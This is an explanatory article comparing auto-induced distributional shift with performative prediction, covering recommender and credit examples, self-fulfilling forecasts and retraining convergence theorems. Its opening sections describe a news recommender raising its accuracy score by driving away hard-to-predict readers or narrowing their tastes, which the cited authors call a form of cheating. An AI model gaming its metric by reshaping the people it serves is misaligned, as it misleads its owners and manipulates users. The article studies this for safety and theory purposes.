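# Auto-induced distributional shift and performative prediction compared

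## When a learner's outputs change its future data

Auto-induced distributional shift and performative prediction both concern machine learning systems whose outputs change the data they later receive. A machine learning system, or learner, is a program that gets better at a task by fitting itself to examples. Learners often affect the examples they receive, although the standard theory assumes they can only observe them. For example, when a map service forecasts light traffic on a road, drivers who read the forecast take that road, and the added traffic makes the forecast wrong.

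Suppose the owners of a news recommender, a program that picks which articles each visitor to a site will see, judge it by how accurately it predicts clicks. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) point out in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* that such a system can raise its score either by making better predictions or by changing its users until they are easier to predict.

In an invented example, a site has 100 readers who all visit equally often. Fifty follow only sport, and the recommender predicts their clicks correctly 95 percent of the time. The other fifty read a bit of everything, and it predicts their clicks correctly 60 percent of the time. Accuracy over the whole readership is 77.5 percent. The site then fills its front page with match reports, and 25 of the mixed readers stop visiting. Accuracy rises to about 83 percent, although the program predicts no individual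 reader's clicks any better than before. Krueger and colleagues regard this as a form of cheating, though nobody had specified that the program shouldn't do it. The owners wanted good predictions about the readers they had, but they measured accuracy over whichever readers remained.

### What the standard theory assumes

In supervised learning, the most common form of machine learning, each example pairs an input x with a correct answer y, called the label. For the recommender, x describes a reader and an article, and y records whether the reader clicked. Training fits a program to a set of examples, called the training data, by adjusting the program's numerical parameters, θ. The fitted program is called a model.

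A loss function ℓ(θ; z) measures how badly the model does on a single example z = (x, y). A common choice is the squared error, (y − ŷ)², where ŷ is the model's prediction. Risk is the expected loss over a whole probability distribution D of examples:

Risk(θ, D) = E[ℓ(θ; z)], with z drawn from D.

Nobody can compute the risk directly because the full distribution is unknown. Training therefore looks for parameters with a low average loss on the training data, in the hope that the risk will also be low.

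The assumption that the data are independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.) justifies this hope. Independent means that the outcome of one draw has no influence on the next, and identically distributed means that every draw comes from the same D. Repeated throws of one die meet both conditions. If the examples a model receives in use come from the same D as its training data, good performance on a large training set is a fair guide to later performance. For the recommender, this requires next month's readers to resemble last month's in number, kind and taste, whatever the site showed them in between. In the formula for risk, D does not depend on θ.

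### Shift from outside and shift from the system itself

Distributional shift is a change over time in the distribution that a system's data come from. The probability of an example factors as P(x, y) = P(x) · P(y|x), so statisticians classify shifts by which factor changes.

Covariate shift is a change in P(x), the mix of inputs. It happens at the imaginary news site when mixed readers leave, because the people who remain click as they always did but fewer of them are mixed readers. Krueger and colleagues give the example of an outlet whose inflammatory articles attract readers with extreme views and put off moderate ones. In the outlet's figures, this sorting can look like an improvement in the recommender.

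Concept shift is a change in P(y|x), the relation between inputs and answers. Here the same people stay and their interests change. If all fifty mixed readers had stayed, and months of match reports had narrowed their tastes until the program predicted 80 percent of their clicks, overall accuracy would have reached 87.5 percent. Krueger and colleagues cite evidence that people find a fake news story more credible after seeing it once, and they infer that such people would probably take more interest in similar stories.

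Neither term specifies what caused the change, which is what matters here. If a model learned to predict crashes from summer driving, its data will shift when it snows in winter, but the model did not cause the snow. The readers who left the news site, by contrast, left because of what the recommender showed them. Krueger and colleagues use "auto-induced distributional shift" for a change in the distribution that would not have happened in the same way without the system.

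Such shift need not be harmful. They mention a system that warns drivers of imminent collisions. If it works, drivers brake and avoid the collisions it predicted, so its predictions turn out false. This changes the data, but preventing collisions is the system's purpose. The recommender's shift is a problem because its owners wanted accurate predictions about their existing readers and ended up with different readers.

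An engineer may not be able to tell from a model's falling accuracy alone whether the model or something external, such as snow, caused the shift. The usual remedy in either case is to retrain the model on fresh data. This is sound when snow is the cause, because retraining doesn't change the weather. When the model itself changes the data, each retrained version changes them again, and it is not obvious that the process ever settles. In *Performative Prediction*, Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2021) see retraining more as a natural way to reach an equilibrium than as a nuisance. At that equilibrium, the model is the best one for the data it produces. They report that retraining is commonly seen as an unwelcome but necessary way to keep up with changing data.

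In supervised learning, a program learns to predict answers on data that the theory treats as fixed, so its task does not include changing the world. In reinforcement learning, a program takes actions in an environment and is meant to change it in ways that bring more reward. Recommenders fit neither description well because engineers often train them with supervised learning methods and then deploy them where their outputs work like actions.

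### Forecasts that make themselves true or false

Social scientists knew about this problem long before recommender systems existed. A self-fulfilling prediction helps bring about what it predicts. Perdomo and colleagues give the example of a bank that charges a loan applicant a high interest rate because it estimates a high risk of default, which makes default more likely. A self-defeating prediction helps prevent what it predicts. Harel (2026), in *Self-defeating and self-fulfilling reactivity*, discusses the philosopher Roger Buck's example of an economist who forecasts a glut of wheat and a fall in its price. Farmers believe the forecast and plant something else, so the glut doesn't happen and the price may even rise a little.

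Whether a prediction is self-defeating or self-fulfilling depends on how people respond to what they expect of others. Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, separates people who do the opposite of what they expect most others to do from people who do the same. Expectations tend to defeat themselves in the first group, which includes drivers avoiding a traffic jam, and to come true in the second, which includes depositors in a bank run.

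In his 1928 book *Wirtschaftsprognose* ("Economic Forecasting"), the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that any widely accepted forecast "itself sets up reactions which doom it to failure", as Friedman recounts in *Fortune Tellers* (2014). Morgenstern illustrated this with an example from the Sherlock Holmes stories. Holmes, fleeing Professor Moriarty, can take the train to Dover or get off at a station on the way. If Moriarty expects him to go to Dover, Holmes should get off early, but if Moriarty expects that, Holmes should stay on, and so on without end. A forecaster who adjusts a forecast for the public's reaction seems to face the same problem, because the public will react to the adjusted forecast too. Morgenstern thought the problem only got worse with more than two people.

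The answer came from *The Predictability of Social Events* (Grunberg and Modigliani, 1954) and from a paper on election forecasts that Herbert Simon published the same year. Palacio-Vera reads both as responses to a debate that the sociologist Robert Merton started in 1948 with an essay on self-fulfilling prophecies. Grunberg and Modigliani distinguished a private prediction, which the forecaster doesn't share and which affects nothing, from a public one, which people read and act on. They granted that private predictions can be correct and concluded that public ones can be too, provided that the outcome is bounded and depends continuously on the forecast.

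*Performative Prediction*, a survey of the later field by Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), gives a graphical argument that some forecast of a single quantity will come true after publication. Let the outcome y lie between 0 and 1, like a candidate's share of the vote, and let R be a continuous response function, so that publishing the forecast ŷ produces the outcome y = R(ŷ). Plot R in a square with the forecast along the bottom and the outcome up the side. Forecast and outcome are equal along the diagonal from the bottom left corner to the top right. The curve of R starts on the left edge, on or above the diagonal, and ends on the right edge, on or below it. Because the curve is continuous, it must meet the diagonal somewhere. At that point ŷ = R(ŷ), so the published forecast comes true.

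R(ŷ) − ŷ is at least zero when ŷ = 0 and at most zero when ŷ = 1, so by the intermediate value theorem it equals zero for some ŷ from 0 to 1. Brouwer's fixed point theorem extends this result to forecasts of several quantities at once.

The theorem guarantees that a correct forecast exists, but not that repeated correction will reach it. Suppose that voters rally to whichever of two candidates the forecast puts behind, so strongly that R(ŷ) = 1 − ŷ. A forecast of 70 percent for one candidate then produces a result of 30 percent. If the forecaster corrects the forecast to 30 percent, the result is 70 percent. Morgenstern's regress continues forever, even though a forecast of 50 percent would have been right at once. Buck had read the theorem as a claim about a series of corrected forecasts that gradually catches up with the public. *Reflexive Prediction* (1965), Grunberg and Modigliani's reply,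 calls this reading a tempting mistake.

In the 1954 model, as Palacio-Vera notes, finding the correct forecast requires knowing the function R, including how far people will believe the forecast, so a correct forecast may exist without anyone ever being able to make it.

The continuity condition has drawn more criticism, and Harel collects several objections. In a town with ten voters, a candidate's share can take only eleven values, so no continuous curve describes it. Newspapers round their polls. Shops price goods at $39.99 because they believe that demand drops suddenly at $40. The objection about discrete values seems weaker in an electorate of millions, where the steps between possible results are tiny. If the response is otherwise smooth, some forecast will come within a few votes of the truth. A sudden change in behaviour at a threshold is a more serious problem, because the curve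 can then jump over the diagonal. If a candidate gets 80 percent after any forecast of up to 50 percent, and 20 percent after any higher one, every possible forecast is wrong. Harel concludes that without continuity a correct public forecast may or may not exist, depending on the case. In economics, Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, studied a model of a whole economy under uncertainty and found that a statistically correct forecast may not exist unless it uses a very narrow class of data.

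*Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) drops the continuity condition, and its proof supplies a procedure for finding the forecast from observed data. The requirement on forecasts is weaker, however. The forecaster may randomize, and forecasts have to match outcomes only on average, with a chosen set of statistical tests defining what that means. In the threshold example, the forecaster could toss a coin between 49 and 51 percent. The average forecast and the average result would then both be 50 percent, although each single forecast would miss by 31 points. Perdomo also proves that forecasts can pass very demanding tests of this kind and still have the largest expected error of any available, because a different forecast would have produced outcomes that were easier to predict.

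### Two research lines

The economists of 1954 considered one central forecast of one aggregate outcome, such as a price. A learner instead makes separate predictions about many individuals, usually from a model too simple to be exactly right, and it can affect both who those individuals are and what they do. Around 2020, two groups of researchers asked different questions about this version of the problem.

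David Krueger, Tegan Maharaj and Jan Leike approached this problem from AI safety, the study of how to keep AI systems from causing unintended harm. They asked when a learner will improve its score by changing the data it later receives, and how a designer might prevent that.

Juan Perdomo, Tijana Zrnic, Celestine Mendler-Dünner and Moritz Hardt, then all at the University of California, Berkeley, approached the problem from machine learning theory and statistics. They describe a model's influence on its data with a distribution map, D(θ), which gives the data distribution that results from deploying the model with parameters θ. They ask when repeated retraining settles on a model that further retraining leaves unchanged, and how good that model's predictions are.

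## How each line defines the shift

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike define auto-induced distributional shift (ADS) in words, as distributional shift that an algorithm's behaviour causes. Perdomo and colleagues start from a mathematical object, the distribution map, and define everything else in terms of it. The two definitions agree on most everyday examples and differ mainly on systems whose effects build up over time.

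### Shift caused by an algorithm

Krueger and colleagues evidently work with this definition, because their simulation of a news site includes readers whose tastes change. In their abstract, they use a narrower description and mention only a change in the distribution of an algorithm's "own inputs". Read strictly, that would leave out changing tastes, because they affect the relation between inputs and answers.

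Showing that a shift is auto-induced requires estimating what the data would have looked like without the system. The definition requires nothing else, so the system doesn't have to make predictions, and people may react to it within minutes or over decades.

The definition also does not imply harm, as the collision-warning example showed. In reinforcement learning, designers usually encourage ADS. In supervised learning, the i.i.d. assumption rules out ADS in theory, but ADS often occurs anyway, for example when a system keeps learning from new data while in use.

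The definition makes the phenomenon easy to recognise, but it isn't enough to calculate how far the distribution will shift or whether it will stop shifting.

### What the distribution map adds

The distribution map D assigns a probability distribution over examples to each parameter setting θ in Θ, the set a learner can choose from. Perdomo and colleagues illustrate it with biased coins, each with a feature X equal to 1 or −1. The model predicts heads with probability ½ + θX, and the coin lands heads with probability ½ + μX + εθX, where μ is the coin's own bias and ε measures how strongly the prediction affects the result. If μ and ε are both 0.2, deploying θ = 0.1 gives coins with X = 1 a 72 percent chance of heads, and deploying θ = 0.3 gives them a 76 percent chance.

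Perdomo and colleagues require the map to stay fixed, so the same model produces the same distribution whenever it is deployed. Researchers call this framework stateless. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) explains that the environment in this framework always reacts to a model as if it were the first one deployed.

This restriction makes the problem well posed. There was already a literature on concept drift, meaning data that change over time for any reason at all, and Perdomo and colleagues regard it as the more general subject. They also note that its generality had made it hard to agree on a common language and objective. If the deployed model alone determines the data, every model has a definite performative risk, its expected loss on the data that it produces:

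PR(θ) = E[ℓ(θ; z)], with z drawn from D(θ).

With a fixed map from θ to the data distribution, models have a clear ranking, even if nobody knows the map. Retraining becomes the repeated application of one fixed function, like the repeated correction of a public forecast. This approach also doesn't require a theory of why people respond as they do. Perdomo and colleagues prove their main results from a limit on how sharply the data respond to small changes in θ, together with conditions on the loss.

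The drawback of the map is that it doesn't show the mechanism behind the shift. Suppose the imaginary news site has 50 sport followers and 50 mixed readers. If 25 mixed readers come to follow only sport, sport followers make up 75 percent of the readership. If 33 mixed readers leave instead, sport followers again make up about 75 percent. D(θ) is practically the same whether the site changes its readers' tastes or loses readers, because a probability distribution records only proportions.

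The map also doesn't specify how long the shift takes. Kehrenberg and colleagues point out that D(θ) describes the data after people have finished reacting. Traffic may settle within hours of a new recommendation, while borrowers may need years. *State Dependent Performative Prediction with Stochastic Approximation* (Li and Wai, 2021) gives the example of a loan applicant who takes months to build up the credit history that a new classifier rewards. If the bank retrains before then, it trains on a population that is still adapting.

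It is also odd that D depends on the exact parameters, since most people see only a model's outputs. Two models that make identical predictions could have different distributions. Kehrenberg and colleagues keep this assumption for most of their survey because it is more general, but they consider it unrealistic in most situations.

### Hard cases

A collision alert that prevents the crash it predicts meets both definitions. The parameters determine which situations trigger a warning, and the warnings change how often those situations end in a crash, so the data depend on θ. But if the loss measures only how well predicted crashes match actual ones, every averted crash counts as an error, and an alert that drivers ignored could have a lower performative risk than one that saved lives. This problem comes from the choice of loss, so a designer who wants fewer crashes has to choose a loss that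 reflects that aim. Drivers who put up with many false alarms from an earlier version may also ignore its better successor, and a stateless map cannot represent this dependence on history.

A simpler case is a traffic forecast that draws drivers onto a road by predicting that it will be clear. The resulting change in traffic is ADS because the forecast caused it. Performative prediction's D(θ) also describes the result reasonably well, because traffic adjusts quickly compared with how often a company might replace its model.

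Krueger and colleagues count effects that pass through human decisions, so their definition covers a credit score that causes extra defaults by leading the bank to raise the borrower's interest rate. They discuss a medical model that predicted a lower pneumonia risk for patients with asthma, who had done well because they received more aggressive care. If doctors had relied on the prediction and treated these patients less aggressively, that would have been harmful ADS. The credit score is also one of the original examples of performative prediction. Kehrenberg and colleagues suggest that a bank might solve the problem by making the interest rate one of the model's inputs. The relation between inputs and defaults could then stay the same, while the mix of inputs would still change with the rates the bank charged. That would turn a concept shift into a covariate shift, and both definitions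 would still apply.

Applicants who alter their features to suit a classifier belong to a field with its own name, strategic classification. Perdomo and colleagues show that it is a special case of performative prediction by writing down its distribution map:

1. Draw a person with features x and true label y from a base distribution, which describes people before they react to any classifier.
2. Let the person choose new features x′ that maximise u(x′, θ) − c(x′, x), where u is the benefit of having those features under classifier θ and c is the cost of changing from x to x′.
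3. Record x′ with the old label y.

"Performative Prediction" simulates a bank that uses a model with weights θ to predict default. Applicants want a low score, so they change their features from x to x′ to maximize the benefit, −θ·x′, minus the cost, which is the squared distance between x′ and x divided by 2ε. Setting the derivative to zero gives −θ − (x′ − x)/ε = 0, so x′ = x − εθ. Everyone moves against the weights, and moves further when ε is larger because a larger ε lowers the cost of change. The simulation used records of 18,357 people with ten features each. People could alter three of these features, such as their number of open credit lines, but doing so did not make them more likely to repay.

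Strategic classification fits the wording of ADS slightly less well. If a bank publishes its criteria in advance, applicants may adapt before the classifier has scored anyone, so the classifier has not yet done anything to cause the shift. The shift still meets the counterfactual test, because it would not have happened without the learner. Krueger and colleagues probably intend to include such cases, since they apply the term to attackers who adapt to a defence.

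A reinforcement learning agent that visits new states also causes ADS. If an agent in a maze learns to turn left where it used to turn right, it sees different rooms, although the maze is the same. In Perdomo and colleagues' framework, θ is the agent's policy, the rule by which it chooses actions, and D(θ) is the distribution of the resulting states and actions. This works if the environment resets before every run. If the agent can break down a wall and the wall stays down, the same policy will produce different data on the next run.

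The definitions diverge most clearly when a language model is trained on text it wrote. Suppose people publish a model's output online, and its developer later collects web pages to train the next version. The model has changed the distribution of its successor's training data, so this is ADS. A distribution map exists only if the current model fully determines the data. That would be true if the developer discarded the old data and trained each version only on text from the version before. But text on the web accumulates: a model in use for two years leaves more text behind than it did after one, and text from older models remains. The same θ then produces different data at different times, so there is no distribution map.

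### Which notion is more general

David Krueger has described ADS as slightly more general than performative prediction because it applies outside prediction. The verbal definition of ADS indeed requires neither a prediction nor a loss function. But performative prediction's distribution map is more general than his comparison suggests. It needs only parameters and a resulting distribution, and a policy for steering a robot can supply both.

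A stronger reason to call ADS broader is that it covers environments with memory. In Krueger and colleagues' simulated news site, readers' interests and their loyalty to the site carry over from one step to the next. Each time a reader sees an article in the top position, that type of reader becomes more interested in its topic. After a few hundred steps, one type of reader usually dominates. A recommender deployed then would face different readers from one deployed at the start, even if the two had identical parameters. A stateless map from θ to data therefore cannot describe this shift, although it counts as ADS.

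Performative prediction is broader in one respect, because the data can depend on the model without undergoing the change that defines ADS. For example, if a bank has used the same credit model for ten years and applicants finished adapting to it long ago, the data are no longer shifting. The problem is still performative, because a different model would produce different applicants.

Perdomo and colleagues say that reinforcement learning can be thought of as a case of performative prediction, and also that anyone can reframe a performative prediction problem as reinforcement learning. These claims can both be true, though they seem to contradict each other, because the two translations treat different things as the learner's action.

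Performative prediction can be treated as reinforcement learning, where the action is deploying a whole model and the reward is low risk on the data that follow. Kehrenberg and colleagues call this a special case of a Markov decision process, the standard model of reinforcement learning, in which each action earns a reward and moves the environment to a new state. If the environment has no memory of earlier deployments, the problem is closer to a bandit problem, in which a gambler tries levers with unknown payoffs. The gambler learns only the payoff of each lever tried, but a bank that deploys a model also sees samples of the resulting data and can calculate how other models would have done on them. An algorithm that used only the payoff would waste this information, which supports Perdomo and colleagues' view that such a broad framework loses much of what makes performative problems tractable.

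In the opposite translation, θ is a policy and a single example z is the complete record of a run. Performative risk is then the negative of the expected reward. Retraining is harder to translate. The reward in a finished run depends only on what happened in it, so if the loss is just the negative of that reward, every policy has the same loss on a fixed set of records, and retraining cannot pick a best one. Retraining therefore needs a way to estimate how a different policy would have fared. Perdomo and colleagues allow for this when they compare retraining to off-policy learning, which improves one policy using data gathered by another.

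*Performative Reinforcement Learning* (Mandal, Triantafyllou and Radanovic, 2022) questions the usual assumption in reinforcement learning that a policy affects which states an agent visits but not the rules of the environment. A self-driving car, for example, may change how pedestrians and other drivers behave. If the rules change with the policy, the possible patterns of behaviour change too, and the original convergence proofs no longer apply directly. The paper concludes that reinforcement learning needs a more general framework than performative prediction.

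### Extensions that narrow the gap

Brown, Hod and Kalemaj (2020), in *Performative Prediction in a Stateful World*, added memory. They replaced the distribution map with a transition map, Tr, which takes both the latest model and the previous distribution:

dₜ = Tr(dₜ₋₁; θₜ).

If Tr ignores the previous distribution, this is the original framework. In one of Brown and colleagues' examples, only a fraction δ of the population responds in each round:

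dₜ = (1 − δ)dₜ₋₁ + δD(θₜ).

This gives a crude but usable description of how a language model's output changes the web. Let D(θ) be the text that the model writes, and suppose the web contains none of it at first. If each round replaces a share δ = 0.1 of the data with text from the same model, that text makes up 10 percent of the data after one round, 19 percent after two and about 27 percent after three. In another example, several groups learn of a bank's new classifiers at different speeds, and the slowest still respond to one that the bank replaced several rounds ago.

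Brown and colleagues show that if the effects of the past fade quickly enough, keeping one model in place leads to the same final distribution from any starting point. In the long run, the distribution therefore depends only on the model, as in a stateless map, although the model that is best for the final distribution may do badly before the distribution settles.

Kim and Perdomo instead restricted the map. In their version, called outcome performativity, predictions change people's outcomes but not their features. Kehrenberg and colleagues formally define the outcome as y = Γ(x, ŷ, ξ), where x is the person's features, ŷ is the prediction for that person and ξ is chance. This supplies part of the missing mechanism, because people respond to the prediction about them and not to the model's parameters. For example, a school district might predict which students will fail to graduate and give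 them extra help. With yes-or-no predictions, the effect on each kind of student depends only on the chance of graduating after a favourable prediction and the chance after an unfavourable one.

Estimating both is difficult when a single model has made all the predictions, because students with the same features have all received the same prediction. The definition also assumes that helping one student takes nothing away from another. This assumption fails for the traffic forecast, because each driver's travel time depends on the forecasts other drivers received.

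For reinforcement learning, Mandal and colleagues let the rewards and the probabilities of moving between states depend on the current policy. Their version is still stateless. In *Performative Reinforcement Learning in Gradually Shifting Environments*, Rank, Triantafyllou and colleagues (2024) also made the environment depend on its own previous rules, so that users of a platform can adapt gradually to a new policy. Of these versions, theirs is probably closest to the ADS that Krueger and colleagues had in mind for agents, although it requires the influence of the past to fade.

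*Evolutionary Prediction Games* (2025) describes a special case of the stateful framework that resembles the news recommender. The population is a mixture of groups, and each group's share changes according to how accurately the model predicts for it. The groups themselves don't change, so this setup captures readers who leave but not readers whose tastes change.

The original map also leaves no room for snow in winter or any other outside cause. Lee and Zrnic (2026), in *Partially Performative Prediction*, mix the two kinds of shift:

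Dₜ(θ) = (1 − αₜ)D(θ) + αₜPₜ.

Pₜ is a distribution that the model cannot affect, and αₜ is its share of the data at time t. When αₜ = 0, the formula reduces to the original framework, and when αₜ = 1, all the shift comes from outside the model's influence. For values in between, the best model can change from one month to the next even if people always respond to predictions in the same way. The formula also separates the auto-induced part of a shift from the rest, though anyone using it would still have to estimate αₜ.

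Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, go furthest, letting the distribution at each step depend in any way on all the models deployed so far. Their setting includes both Brown and colleagues' gradual response and Lee and Zrnic's mixture as special cases, and it comes close to ADS in breadth. Without restrictions, the data may never settle, so they use a weaker test. They compare the average loss of the deployed models with that of the best single model on the data the deployed models produced. They do not compare it with the loss on the data that other models would have produced. A recommender that had driven away every reader it found hard to predict could therefore pass, provided that no single model would have better predicted the clicks it received.

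## Stability and optimality in performative prediction

A bank considering a new credit model can compare it with the current one in two ways. It can score both models on the data that resulted from using the current model, or score each model on the data that would result from using that model. The two comparisons can favor different models. Each leads to its own definition of a good model, and much of the theory of performative prediction concerns how much the models that meet these definitions can differ.

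### Two definitions of a good model

Risk(φ, D(θ)) is the expected loss of model φ on the data that result from deploying model θ. Perdomo and colleagues call this the decoupled performative risk, because the model being evaluated need not be the one that shaped the data. When the two models are the same, it is the performative risk, PR(θ) = Risk(θ, D(θ)).

A model θₛ is performatively stable if no other model does better on the data that θₛ produces:

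Risk(θₛ, D(θₛ)) ≤ Risk(φ, D(θₛ)) for every φ.

A model θₒ is performatively optimal if no other model has a lower performative risk:

Risk(θₒ, D(θₒ)) ≤ Risk(φ, D(φ)) for every φ.

Stability and optimality can be shown on a grid with a row for each model the bank could deploy and a column for each model it could evaluate. Each cell holds the risk of the column's model on the data that results from deploying the row's model, so the diagonal cells hold the performative risks. A model is stable if its diagonal cell is the lowest in its row, and optimal if its diagonal cell is the lowest on the diagonal. An optimal model therefore never has a higher performative risk than a stable one, but neither property implies the other.

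Stability is much easier to check than optimality. As Hardt and Mendler-Dünner point out, the bank only has to collect data under its current model, fit the best model to those data, and see whether the new model beats the current one. To check optimality, it would have to know how well each other model would perform on the data that model would produce, which means either deploying the other models or working out how people would react to them. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare a stable model to an echo chamber, since no other model does better on the data the stable model produces.

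### The biased coin

The coin example from the previous section can be worked out in full. The forecast is ½ + θX, the true chance of heads is ½ + μX + εθX, and the loss is the squared error. As before, μ and ε are both 0.2.

If a coin's true chance of heads is p and the forecast is q, the expected squared error is p(1 − p) + (q − p)². The first term is noise that no forecast can remove, and it is largest for a fair coin. The other term is the cost of missing the true chance. Coins with X = 1 and X = −1 are mirror images and have the same expected loss, so the risk of model φ on the data from model θ is

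Risk(φ, D(θ)) = ¼ − (μ + εθ)² + (φ − μ − εθ)².

Only the last term contains φ, so the best model for these data is φ = μ + εθ. A stable model is the best model for its own data, so θ = μ + εθ, which gives θ = μ/(1 − ε) = 0.25.

Setting φ = θ before minimising gives PR(θ) = ¼ − 2μθ + (1 − 2ε)θ², which is lowest at the optimum, θ = μ/(1 − 2ε) ≈ 0.333. If forecasts did not affect the coins, ε would be zero and both formulas would give the ordinary supervised solution, θ = μ = 0.2.

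| Model | θ | Forecast for X = 1 | True chance once deployed | Performative risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary solution | 0.2 | 0.700 | 0.740 | 0.1940 |
| Stable | 0.25 | 0.750 | 0.750 | 0.1875 |
| Optimal | 0.333 | 0.833 | 0.767 | 0.1833 |

The stable model is calibrated, so coins to which it gives a 75 percent chance of heads land heads 75 percent of the time. The optimal model overstates the chance by almost seven percentage points but still has the lower loss. The overstatement adds about 0.0044 to its loss, but the more extreme forecast also makes the coins more lopsided, which reduces the noise by more than that, from 0.1875 to 0.1789. If forecasting a higher chance of heads instead made heads less likely, with ε = −0.2, the optimal model would understate the chance, forecasting 64 percent for coins that landed heads 67 percent of the time.

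Suppose a company deploys the optimal model and then retrains it. On the company's current data, the best model is θ = 0.267, and switching to it appears to cut the loss from 0.1833 to 0.1789. But the switch makes the coins less lopsided, and the loss is actually 0.186. Each later round also looks like an improvement on the company's data but raises the loss, and retraining converges to the stable model, with a loss of 0.1875.

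### The convergence theorem

In repeated risk minimization, each round of retraining replaces the current model θₜ with θₜ₊₁ = G(θₜ), where G(θ) is the model with the lowest risk on D(θ). A model is stable if G(θ) = θ. For the coins, G(θ) = 0.2 + 0.2θ, so the stable model is θ = 0.25. Starting from θ = 0, retraining gives 0.2, 0.24, 0.248 and 0.2496, and each round removes 80 percent of the remaining distance to 0.25.

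The main theorem of Perdomo and colleagues gives conditions under which this happens in general. It depends on three quantities.

The sensitivity ε limits how strongly the data react to the model. A distribution map is ε-sensitive if

W₁(D(θ), D(φ)) ≤ ε|θ − φ| for all θ and φ,

where |θ − φ| is the ordinary distance between two settings of the parameters and W₁ is the Wasserstein-1 distance, or earth mover's distance. If each distribution is a pile of earth, W₁ is the least work needed to reshape one pile into the other, counting work as the amount of earth times the distance it travels. Raising θ by 0.1 changes the outcome of 2 percent of the coins, and each of those outcomes moves a distance of 1, between tails (0) and heads (1). W₁ is therefore 0.02, and the ε in the coin example is also its sensitivity.

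A loss is γ-strongly convex, for a constant γ > 0, if it curves upward as a function of θ at least as sharply as the parabola (γ/2)θ². Any set of data then has a single best model, and the risk rises at least quadratically with distance from that model.

A loss is β-smooth if its gradient with respect to θ changes by at most β for each unit that either θ or a data point moves.

The theorem states that if the loss is γ-strongly convex and β-smooth, and D is ε-sensitive with ε < γ/β, then exactly one stable model θₛ exists and repeated risk minimization converges to it from any starting point:

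|θₜ − θₛ| ≤ (εβ/γ)ᵗ |θ₀ − θₛ|.

For the coins, γ and β both equal 2, so the threshold for ε is 1. The factor εβ/γ is 0.2, which is the rate in the sequence above.

The proof shows that G brings any two models θ and φ closer together. Let a = G(θ) and b = G(φ) be the best models for the data induced by θ and φ, respectively.

1. Since a minimises the risk on D(θ), strong convexity means that this risk is already climbing at b. Its slope there, in the direction from a to b, is at least γ|b − a|.
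2. Since b minimises the risk on D(φ), the slope of that risk at b in the same direction cannot be positive. If it were, a small step back towards a would lower the risk.
3. At the point b, then, the slopes on the two distributions differ by at least γ|b − a|.
4. Smoothness limits this difference. Moving a data point by a distance r changes the slope by at most βr. Turning D(φ) into D(θ) moves the data by at most ε|θ − φ| on average, so the slope changes by at most εβ|θ − φ|.
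5. Hence γ|b − a| ≤ εβ|θ − φ|. Dividing by γ gives |G(θ) − G(φ)| ≤ (εβ/γ)|θ − φ|.

If εβ/γ is below 1, each round of retraining shrinks the distance between any two models to at most εβ/γ times its previous value. Retraining is then a contraction, so by Banach's fixed point theorem it has exactly one fixed point and converges to it from any starting model. Setting φ = θₛ and applying the inequality repeatedly gives the rate of convergence. The theorem therefore gives a way to reach the fixed point, which the existence results of the 1950s did not.

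The argument assumes that the bank sees the whole distribution in every round. Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining on finite samples gets close to the stable model and stays there with high probability, but they need the stricter condition ε < γ/2β, and the number of samples in their bound grows exponentially with the number of features. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe a later proof that needs only ε < γ/β. It shows that a model updated and redeployed after every observation converges to θₛ, with an expected squared distance that falls roughly in inverse proportion to the number of observations. The bank can also collect more data before each deployment. This takes fewer deployments but more data overall, and it works better when people react strongly to the model.

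### When retraining fails to settle

Perdomo and colleagues give a minimal example in which retraining fails to converge. The model is a single forecast θ between 0 and 1, with squared error as the loss. The outcome is 1 if the forecast is below ½, and 0 otherwise. After a forecast of 0 the outcome is 1, so retraining changes the forecast to 1. The outcome is then 0, so retraining changes the forecast back to 0, and the cycle repeats forever.

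No stable forecast exists here, because every forecast produces an outcome that a different forecast would have matched exactly. The only optimal forecast is θ = ½, with a loss of ¼. The loss function meets the theorem's conditions, but the distribution map is not ε-sensitive for any ε, because an arbitrarily small change in θ across ½ changes the outcome by 1.

Without strong convexity, limiting the reaction does not guarantee that retraining converges. Let the loss be βyθ, with θ between −1 and 1, and let the outcome be y = εθ. This loss is linear in θ, so it is convex but not strongly convex. If the current θ is slightly positive, so is y, and the best model for the data is θ = −1. In the next round y is negative and the best model is θ = 1. Retraining alternates between the two extremes however small ε is, even though θ = 0 is a stable model. In ordinary supervised learning, by contrast,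 strong convexity mainly speeds up training, which still reaches a best model when the loss is only convex.

A further example shows that the theorem's threshold cannot be higher. With squared error and an outcome of y = 1 + εθ, γ equals β, so the threshold is 1, and each round replaces the forecast θ with 1 + εθ. If ε = 0.5, retraining from zero gives 1, 1.5, 1.75 and so on, approaching the stable value of 2. If ε = 1, the forecast rises by 1 every round and no stable value exists. If ε = 2, there is a stable value at −1, but retraining diverges from every other starting point. Starting from zero, for example, it gives 1, 3, 7 and 15.

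These examples show that none of the theorem's conditions can be dropped altogether. But retraining doesn't always fail when a condition is violated, and on specific problems it often works far beyond the threshold.

### How bad a stable model can be

Perdomo and colleagues also bound the distance between stable and optimal models. If a loss changes by at most L for each unit that a data point moves, is γ-strongly convex, and D is ε-sensitive, then

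|θₒ − θₛ| ≤ 2Lε/γ.

Let d be the distance between the two models. The stable model θₛ has the lowest loss on the data it induces, so by strong convexity the optimal model's loss on those data is higher by at least (γ/2)d². Moving from those data to the data the optimal model induces can lower its loss by at most Lεd. Since the optimal model's performative risk is no higher than the stable model's, Lεd must be at least (γ/2)d², and dividing by d gives the bound d ≤ 2Lε/γ.

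For the coins, if θ stays between 0 and 0.5 so that every forecast is a valid probability, L is 1 and the bound is 0.2. The actual distance is 0.083.

The bound seems to suggest that retraining is good enough in practice. Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021), in *Outside the Echo Chamber*, showed that it can be useless exactly where retraining is guaranteed to converge. In the simplest version of their example, θ is a number between −1 and 1, deploying θ produces the data point z = εθ, and the loss is −βθz + (γ/2)θ². The best model for the data from θ is (εβ/γ)θ, so for any ε below γ/β retraining shrinks θ towards zero, the only stable model. The performative risk is

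PR(θ) = (γ/2 − εβ)θ².

The bracket is positive when ε is below γ/2β, which makes zero the best model, and negative when ε is above γ/2β, which makes zero the worst. Retraining therefore converges to the model with the highest performative risk for every ε between γ/2β and γ/β.

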